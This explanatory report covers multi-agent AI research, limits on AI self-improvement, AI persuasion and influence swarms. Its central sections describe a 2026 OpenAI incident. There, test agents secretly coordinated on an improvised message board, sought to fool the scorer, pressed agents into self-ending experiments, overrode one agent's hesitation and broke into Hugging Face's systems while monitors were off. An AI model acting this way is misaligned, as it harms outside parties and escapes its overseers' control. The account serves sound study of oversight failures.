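Teams usually use more compute than the single agents they beat, which makes it hard to tell whether teamwork or compute made the difference. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects. Their team had a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on a small model. An automatic process then improved the team's instructions, using no more model calls than it used to improve the instructions of a single agent.

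The team completed 103 of 134 simulated household tasks and the single agent completed 101, a difference that could easily be chance. Once running, the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. On a simulated shopping site, it did somewhat worse than the single agent. The process had reduced the planner's and critic's instructions to nothing, and neither role changed what the executor did. This was a three-member team using a weak model on short tasks, so we can learn little from it about large teams of strong models.

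Even with stronger teams, whether teamwork appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies. In one of them, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and five agents that debated the answer were right 71.5% of the time. But a vote among five agents that never communicated was right 74.7% of the time and cost less than the debate. Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that could also take several attempts or had a similar budget.

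Sajjadi Mohammadabadi explains that if all the agents start with the same information, their messages can't contain new evidence about the answer. Discussion is then just another way to use compute for thinking. A team can gain more when its members have read different documents or tried different experiments. Wang and colleagues' agents could share different evidence because each could test its own ideas and post the results.

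The benefit of adding agents also depends on the kind of task. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30. On school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time. The chance that at least one of 30 agents was right was 54%, but voting captured almost none of that gain, because the most common answer was usually the one a single agent would have given. A team needs some way to recognise the right answer when only a few members have it, as Lean can for a proof.

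When agents could see one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy rose by 26.5 points with one other agent and by only slightly more, 26.6 points, with 29 others. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute much of this gain to the extra chance to reason, because the models had to give their first answer before explaining it.

Averaging worked even less well. When models estimated uncertain quantities, combining their guesses reduced the error by only about 6%, because copies of a model tend to be wrong in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, *N* agents are worth only

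*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 100 copies count as about nine, and even 10,000 count as fewer than ten. Karnofsky's huge population would therefore have much less variety of judgement than its size suggests.

Scientists at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley released a paper on 17 September that offers stronger evidence for using teams. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher on certain tests than individual agents did, even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources, and a single agent failed completely at one task. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. It isn't clear yet whether this holds beyond a few examples.

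The experiments suggest that large teams of agents will be better at some routes to power than at others. When an agent tries to break into a computer, the result is usually clear at once, and its teammates can build on what it found. In Wang and colleagues' test of attacks on a web browser, teams of ten averaged 5.4 on a 16-step scale, compared with 3.75 for single agents. By contrast, it may take months to find out whether an agent's plan for a military campaign or an election was any good, and by then it is too late to choose the best of 100 attempts.

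### Whether faster research makes AI more capable

A swarm that only saves time might still lead to more capable AI, because swarms can do AI research. According to Understanding AI, faster experiments can make the next model smarter, even though they won't improve the agents that run them. If each new model does the same for its successor, the result is the acceleration that Christiano fears, which writers call an intelligence explosion. Brown doesn't expect research to go 100 times faster any time soon, but he didn't rule out three times faster. The first company to achieve such a speedup might gain a research lead that it could use for political ends.

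Ramez Naam, a futurist who generally doubts the AI companies' boldest claims, argues that more agents mostly increase speed and do much less to solve harder problems. He distinguishes several rates of diminishing returns. If output grows as a power of the number of agents, doubling it takes 4 times as many agents at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many at 0.2 and 1,024 times as many at 0.1. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only the same fixed amount. If going from one agent to ten added 10 points to a test score, going from one to a billion would add 90. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse.

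He also notes that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments grows as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1. But researchers use tokens for many things besides experiments, and a shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments however much the agents helped.

Naam and Ord are partly measuring different things. A test score has a maximum, so the curve has to flatten as a team approaches it, even if the team keeps completing more work. An exponent for the amount of work may describe very well how quickly a team completes tasks that one agent could have done, but it can't be used to predict whether the team will have an idea that no single agent would have had. Naam expects that an intelligence explosion would need such ideas.

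Models of an intelligence explosion often assume much more favourable returns. In one by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, Naam reports, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. This corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4, which means researchers would help one another more than they hindered one another. However, the paper counts "effective" labour. If that measure already allows for duplicated work, the paper's figure isn't directly comparable with Ord's.

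To see how much depends on the exponent, suppose that each software improvement lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Assumption | Twice the researchers do | Time for the next improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Ord's range (0.5) | 1.4 times as much | 6% longer |
| High end of Ord's range (0.7) | 1.6 times as much | 8% shorter |
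| Davidson and Eth (1) | 2 times as much | 25% shorter |
| Chan and colleagues (about 1.4) | 2.6 times as much | 42% shorter |

Progress slows down at one end of Ord's range and speeds up at the other. With logarithmic returns, it would eventually slow down no matter how little the difficulty increased. In a July interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord thought that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, though he considered one credible.

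In all four rows, the exponent also stays the same however many researchers there are. Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, finds this assumption implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research has a serial bottleneck too, because training a model involves long chains of calculations, each of which depends on the one before.

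The researchers also need different ideas. Trammell suggests that 100 Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He says copies of a model are currently much less varied than a human team of the same size, but he expects developers to make them more varied eventually. He also thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-off gain in coordination, since copies share what they know easily.

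In his model, progress at any moment is limited by either the amount of research effort or the technology for dividing up that effort and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. If this technology improves as quickly as research effort grows, the usual case for an intelligence explosion stands. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

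Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the tools for coordinating AI agents improve. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether those tools let more agents contribute before they start duplicating one another's work.

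## AI agents that coordinated without being told to

The agents in these teams worked together because a developer had set them up to. Agents have also coordinated without being asked to, in a controlled experiment and in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. In the OpenAI incident, agents that should have been working alone worked together and attacked another company.

### Agreeing on a meaningless choice

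In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) simulated groups of up to 1,000 agents that each supported one of two options. The options had meaningless names such as "k" and "z", because models tend to prefer "yes" to "no" whatever the others choose. Each group started evenly split. The program then picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. It repeated this until all the agents agreed or time ran out. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and their instructions didn't mention following the majority.

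In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while agents running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never reached it.

The researchers measured how strongly the majority pulls on each agent. Let *m* be the share of the group that supports the leading option minus the share that supports the other, so a 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2. The chance that the next agent chooses the leading option is roughly

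*P* = ½ (1 + tanh(β*m*)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, depends on the model and the size of the group. If β is 0, the agent might as well toss a coin. With a 60–40 split, the agent picks the leading option about 60% of the time when β is 1, which merely preserves the split, and 77% of the time when β is 3. A small lead therefore tends to grow only if β is above 1. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

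Unanimity requires a stronger pull toward the majority, meaning a higher β. Even when a group almost agrees, each agent still has a chance of about *e*^(−2β) of picking the other option, so a group of *N* agents has about *N* × *e*^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one only when β is greater than half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each model has a maximum group size beyond which unanimity is unrealistic.

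| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 |

Above this size, the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially. De Marzo and his co-authors also let a group of 150 Llama agents split whenever it failed to agree, and it kept splitting until the resulting groups were small enough to agree.

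More capable models could generally agree in larger groups. The weaker ones were about as good at counting the choices, so misreading the list doesn't seem to explain why they failed to agree. But capability isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-4o came out a month after this version of GPT-4 Turbo and had a group-size limit less than a tenth as large. The evidence for the largest groups is also thin, because the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents only once.

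The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. It relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) describes this estimate as debated. Keeping up 200 relationships takes years of shared history, whereas each agent received a complete list of everyone's choices. Nobody gave people the same test, but a thousand people with such a list might well agree on a letter too.

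Agreeing on a label also doesn't require agents to divide up work, find out what others know or resist a majority that is wrong. De Marzo told Öz that "a basic ingredient is in place", but that the results don't show agents can already work together on complex tasks. He warned that agents that each behave well could settle on a harmful norm purely by conforming.

### A message board that OpenAI didn't plan

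Two years later, much more capable agents did work together on complex tasks. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, describes how they collaborated.

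An agent stuck on an impossible problem noticed that others were using the same internal service for installing software. On the evening of 8 July it left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and many agents looked for ways to disguise how they got their answers.

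Most of the agents never found the message board, and those that did tended to have hopeless tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board.

The agents with impossible problems had an incentive to cooperate. Each was trying to get a passing score for itself, but a general way to fool the automatic scorer would have helped them all. One agent's success took nothing away from the others, so they could benefit from sharing what they found even if they didn't care about one another.

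### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first note, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same problem to solve as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger budget. The older agent sent over its notes and let the new one take charge of the research. The new agent could skip work the older one had already done, and it went on to assign tasks to hundreds of other agents.

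The agents that took these assignments often passed parts of them on. METR examined 30 random agents and found that nine had received work traceable to this one coordinator. The agents also developed shared commands, such as HOLD and VETO, to avoid interfering with one another. During the attack they specialised in different parts of the job, while a few coordinators handed out assignments.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this a sprawling hierarchy, but it was a loose one, because even the successor sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents also didn't always follow one another's commands. One complained that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

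Some agents took risks for the group. An agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its own run, but other agents can if they receive the result. The coordinator appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try such experiments. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while providing useful information.

This looks like the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected in groups of copies, but the volunteers often gave up little. Many thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the answer, and recruiters used this as an argument for volunteering. These cases therefore don't show whether the agents would have given up a score they expected to get.

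METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a lot of time. It also admits it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents didn't find the general method they were looking for during the period METR studied.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version didn't. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, when any of them could have submitted its answer and passed. Exchanging more messages hadn't corrected the mistake, because all the agents were relying on the same paper. They were also nearly all copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same errors.

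### Agents that refused

Some agents read the board and declined to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others took part but objected to particular tactics. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited the others to consent or veto, and another agent rejected the plan. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, said the agent that objected had also found the stolen logins used in the attack.

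OpenAI and METR don't say how many agents refused on principle, but the number was probably small. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, and the rest may have been busy with something else rather than refusing.

Messages from other agents could also overcome an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after writing that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had approved anything. This conformity is more dangerous than agreeing on a letter, because an agent that would have stopped on its own went ahead on the word of another agent with no more authority than it had.

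### How long people took to notice

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. |
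| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents that are using a message board, but decide not to stop the test. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the board. |
| 8 July | Agents create a new board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack. |

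The agents formed a working group of about 50 in three hours. After they started the new board, OpenAI took 11 days to notice suspicious activity. It didn't understand what the agents were doing until nearly ten weeks after the first note in May. The agents' speed explains only part of this delay. People had seen the message boards twice before July, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't realise what the boards meant.

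OpenAI had automatic monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

Even after the attack, people couldn't read everything the agents had written. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' work, many of them several million tokens long. If the records averaged only one million tokens, one person working full time and reading 240 words a minute would need about 34 years to finish them.

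The investigators had six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and warns that the model's summaries may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The investigators checked samples by hand, but some of the accounts of individual agents still depend on the model's judgement, though the message count does not.

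Commenters on LessWrong also criticised the terms of the investigation. OpenAI limited it to a set period and seven questions, and could remove information that wasn't public. METR says in the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. The investigation's scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### What OpenAI had trained its models to do

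The coordination was unplanned, and many accounts call it spontaneous, but OpenAI had trained its main models to cooperate with other agents through an official messaging tool. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training sometimes improvised other channels when they didn't have the tool, and training reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July activity, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

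That research model had also been in training while the earlier message board was running, so its agents may have been repeating something that had worked before. Similarly, employees who are rewarded for teamwork all year might compare answers when they take an individual exam in the same room.

The training explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own review of its records. The best test would compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether they had learned to work with other agents. Outsiders can't run that test on the research model because OpenAI has restricted access to it, and METR could not query it either. METR mentions reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one OpenAI model.

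### A hive, a tribe or a learned habit

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares swarms of agents to bee colonies in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*. Bees divide up their work without orders from the queen, and he suggests it may be better to think of the colony as a single mind. If groups of AI agents work this way, the incident is an early and limited example of the cooperation that Karnofsky had to assume and that Christiano fears from far more capable systems.

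The incident partly supports Karnofsky's assumption. Copies of a model found one another and began cooperating within hours, and most of them joined a project that they recognised as outside their task. But they didn't act like a single mind, since recruiters put pressure on other agents, and some agents refused to help or blocked others' work. The agents also shared an interest in passing a test, which is very different from wanting to overthrow anyone, and they didn't have to keep a secret from people for long. In the cases METR saw where agents considered falsifying their records, they wrote about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people.

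Michael Morris, who studies how groups form norms, thinks the agents in the July records resembled a human tribe and that "swarm" is the wrong word for them. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, uses "swarm" for groups such as flocks of birds, in which each member reacts to its neighbours and nobody leads. Members of human tribes also copy useful behaviour, admire those who make sacrifices and preserve what earlier members learned. He sees all of this in the records, from the shared commands to the experiments that agents ran to their own disadvantage, and considers it a much more powerful form of collective intelligence than a swarm.

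By Morris's definitions, the agents that chose between "k" and "z" behaved like a swarm, since each just responded to the others' choices. "Tribe" describes the July group better, because it had roles, leaders and written records that newcomers could use. Such a group may depend on its coordinators, whereas a swarm has no leader to remove. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack, and activity on the board fell sharply. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Since many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, we can't tell whether losing the leaders mattered more than losing so many agents.

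Morris goes too far when he says that the behaviour emerged spontaneously and in the same steps as human culture. The models had been trained in teamwork, and they had also learned from huge amounts of human writing, which is full of examples of people managing, volunteering and writing handover notes. The agents could therefore imitate practices that early humans had to invent.

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible problems, enormous budgets and a poorly secured place to work, with the usual safeguards switched off. The writers still think such systems can do terrible damage, but they worry more about people using them to cause it deliberately.

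This explanation fits the evidence well and is somewhat encouraging, because a company can repair its security and change its training. OpenAI says it is now teaching models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them, and to stop when a task is impossible. But the takeover argument depends less on whether the agents had a will of their own than the essay implies. Hugging Face lost control of parts of its systems either way, and a habit that every copy has learned can spread through a group as easily as a shared desire.

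The test conditions clearly mattered. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. That would be a large improvement for a single agent, but it is less reassuring with tens of thousands of agents, because one note was enough to start the board.

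## Persuasion experiments and AI personas that act together

The agents in OpenAI's July incident influenced one another by posting messages. AI systems can also write to people, and researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI changes what someone believes or does. Writing fast is a large advantage, but people have to be willing to talk, and running more copies of an AI doesn't make them more willing.

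### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led three large studies of AI persuasion. Of these, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests speed most directly. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held typed conversations with AI models or with other people.

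Besides ordinary members of the public, the researchers recruited human persuaders who would be hard to beat: world championship debaters, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

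In the first three experiments, each conversation concerned one of ten British policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the last column of the table shows how much further each persuader moved ratings than that chat did.

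| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | | | 6.9 |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 8 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

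The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's effect was over three times as large, but this ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is also much easier than committing to a monthly payment.

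### Whether speed or length makes the difference

To find out why AI did better, the researchers invited 43 debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then made 54% more factual claims, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

Slowing the AI down had a much larger effect. In conversations where the researchers limited its messages to about the length of the debaters' and made it wait about as long before replying, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

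This is unusually good evidence that output alone can give AI an advantage over people, because the researchers randomly chose which participants got the restricted version, and both versions ran on the same models. At full output, AI beat some of the best debaters in the world, but at a human pace it only drew with them. Even then it had some advantage, writing about 350 words per conversation to the debaters' 280, because people exchanged more messages with it.

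However, the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and length, because the restricted AI was both slower and briefer. Separating them would require testing one version that sends long messages after a long wait and another that sends short messages immediately. Length seems the more likely cause. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and made about 37 claims that a fact-checker could verify, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. Participants also thought the restricted AI had weaker arguments and taught them less. Their sense that it understood them fell too, but only about half as much as those two ratings.

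Hackenburg and his co-authors don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it.

Even if messages persuade because they are long, only a fast writer can produce them while participants wait. A debater writing at the usual pace would need about 56 minutes for 1,900 words, and few participants would wait that long. But extra speed soon stops helping, because people need time to read. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 73 seconds to read a 294-word message, so an AI that writes it in a hundredth of a second gains almost nothing over one that takes a second.

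The advantage may be smaller outside a typed chat. People speak about four times as fast as they type, and an AI can't usefully talk much faster than a listener can follow. The experiment also stopped the human persuaders from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker can use prepared answers or, as Grace's argument about tools suggests, let an AI draft them.

### More claims, and fewer of them true

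Factual claims had also proved important in an earlier, much larger study. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly assigned each model a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence.

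Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. "Deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens sympathetically and draws out the other person's experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

A human expert may know many facts about one issue but has to remember and type them. A language model can produce two dozen relevant claims within seconds on any of the 707 issues, although many may be false. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. At those rates, inaccurate claims rose from about two per conversation to nine or ten.

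The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of saying so much, rather than what persuades people. One model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, readers can't be relied on to catch the falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

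Speed can also help an AI choose what to say. In some of the 2025 conversations, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This best-of-*n* method, which also made separate teams of agents effective, raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average gain was less than one point.

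Persuasive AI may not remain limited to a few large companies, since many small open models run on a laptop. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average.

### Effects that fade and people who don't reply

The persuasive effects in these experiments faded over time. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When researchers contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

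Repeated conversations might make an opinion last, and copies of a model could hold them every week more cheaply than canvassers could. Nobody has yet tested whether this works.

Changing an opinion may also do little to change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across their experiments, the effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. An AI that moves opinions by 14 points could therefore move votes by more than that, or hardly at all.

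All these participants had signed up for paid research. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people's attention. To find out how hard that is, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73, or under 1%, made at least two statements in a conversation with the chatbot.

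Chen and colleagues' own persuasion experiments, with 10,417 participants, found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. Differences between the studies may explain why the later result against debaters seems to conflict with this one. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and it wrote only 258 to 281 words in a typical conversation. A coached debater wrote about as much in the later study, so the chatbot made little use of its capacity to write more. The models were also older, and they were compared with videos rather than live debaters.

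Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 for each person they persuade, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that video advertising loses 99% of its measured effect in real life, where people ignore advertisements, while chatbots lose none of theirs. The median estimate from the 12 experts they consulted was that video would keep 14% of its effect. With that figure, advertising would cost about $7 per person, far less than the chatbot.

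### A day's work for 10,000 copies

A canvasser who worked for eight hours without a gap between conversations could hold 34 of them at 14 minutes each, the typical length in the opinion experiments. If 10,000 copies of a model worked around the clock, each talking to one person at a time, together they could hold about 1.03 million conversations of the same length in a day, about 30,000 times as many.

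Suppose the operator shows an advertisement to 1.03 million people, one person for each available conversation, and they respond as Chen and colleagues' audience did.

| Stage | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | 1,030,000 | assumed, to match capacity |
| Have a conversation | 9,100 | measured: 73 of 8,253 |
| Support the policy just afterwards | 1,180 more | measured: 13 per 100 in one experiment |
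| Support it five weeks later | 455 more | measured: 5 per 100 |
| Support it ten months later | about 170 more | assumed: the share that lasted in the 2026 experiments |

The copies could have held a million conversations, but they would have produced only a few hundred lasting changes of mind. About 90 of the 10,000 copies could have held all 9,100 conversations, so the rest would not have been needed. The copies would still do the work of about 265 fully booked canvassers, for far less than the canvassers' wages.

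Filling every slot would require showing the advertisement to about 116 million people every day, close to half of all American adults. This would cost about $3.8 million a day at the prices Chen and colleagues paid, including the $1 reward. Each day's spending would leave about 51,000 additional supporters five weeks later, or $74 for each.

Even these figures are probably too high. The measured effects come from paid survey participants, who seemed more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Supporting a policy also differs from voting for a candidate. But a few hundred votes can decide an election, as in Florida in 2000, so a small effect could matter if an operator knew where to use it.

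A company that owned a popular chatbot wouldn't need to advertise for an audience, because people start the conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 121 million people a day were already using the main chatbots in March 2025. But users might leave if they noticed the company campaigning.

### Many voices with one author

Copies don't have to coordinate to hold separate conversations. Coordination matters more when an operator wants many accounts to look like independent people who happen to agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about this in an article that the journal *Science* published as a policy forum in 2026. Bostrom is one of its 22 authors. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

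- keep lasting identities and memories,
- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
- adapt as people and platforms respond,
- need very little human supervision, and
- can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts, or bots, tended to post the same text at the same times, so platforms learned to look for that similarity. AI agents with different personalities, slang and posting habits would be harder to link.

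Schroeder and colleagues worry most about what they call synthetic consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it. In an online discussion about closing a local hospital, for example, 30 real people might oppose the closure and 10 support it. If an operator adds 50 personas who support it, a newcomer sees 60 of 90 participants in favour, although three quarters of the real people are against.

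This can work even when the personas' arguments are weak, as long as the personas appear to be independent of one another. Fifty personas that always agree provide no more evidence than one, but a reader who believes they are separate will count all 50. In the case Christiano described, an AI did something similar on a tiny scale by creating a second agent to pose as a supportive user on GitHub.

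A swarm could also post different versions of a message, measure the response to each and spread the most successful ones. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms may run millions of such tests, far faster than people could.

An AI can easily write a million versions of a post, but it needs readers to find out which ones work better. Suppose 1% of readers share one version and 1.2% share another. By common statistical standards, a tester would need about 43,000 readers for each version to detect the difference reliably. A million such tests would need 86 billion views. Larger differences take fewer readers to detect, and a swarm could still try many more versions than a human team. But the size of its audience would limit how quickly it learned.

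Most of the article is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe are conditional and depend largely on whether platforms reward coordinated posting. In their main example of an earlier campaign, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human operators, which AI could overcome. But the figures fit equally well with the view that AI wouldn't have helped, since faster writing wouldn't have brought the posts to the other 99% of users.

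### What influence operations have achieved

In the case closest to a swarm in recent reporting, the Israeli company IntelEye bought about 10,000 social media accounts and had AI agents run about 1,000 of them, according to the Israeli news site ynet's summary of a *New York Times* investigation. The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and joined arguments about Israel's election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him.

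IntelEye's co-founder denies that this was an influence campaign. He says it was research into how people could misuse such models, and that the model chose the topics and wording itself. Meta says the accounts looked like a coordinated attempt to create fake identities across several platforms, and that its automatic systems removed most of them. If this description of events is accurate, agents can already run a thousand personas with little supervision. It includes no evidence that the personas changed anyone's mind, and because they argued for both sides, it doesn't establish whether a swarm can artificially create agreement.

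The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel* (2025) describes another operation, in which 1,300 fake British profiles argued about Scottish independence and Brexit. The profiles stopped posting for 16 days when Iran lost its internet connection, which is good evidence that someone in Iran was running them. Cyabra, the company that found the network, counted 224 million views from just over 3,000 posts. That average of about 75,000 views a post is very high for fake accounts, and Cyabra has a reason to report large numbers because it sells tools for detecting disinformation.

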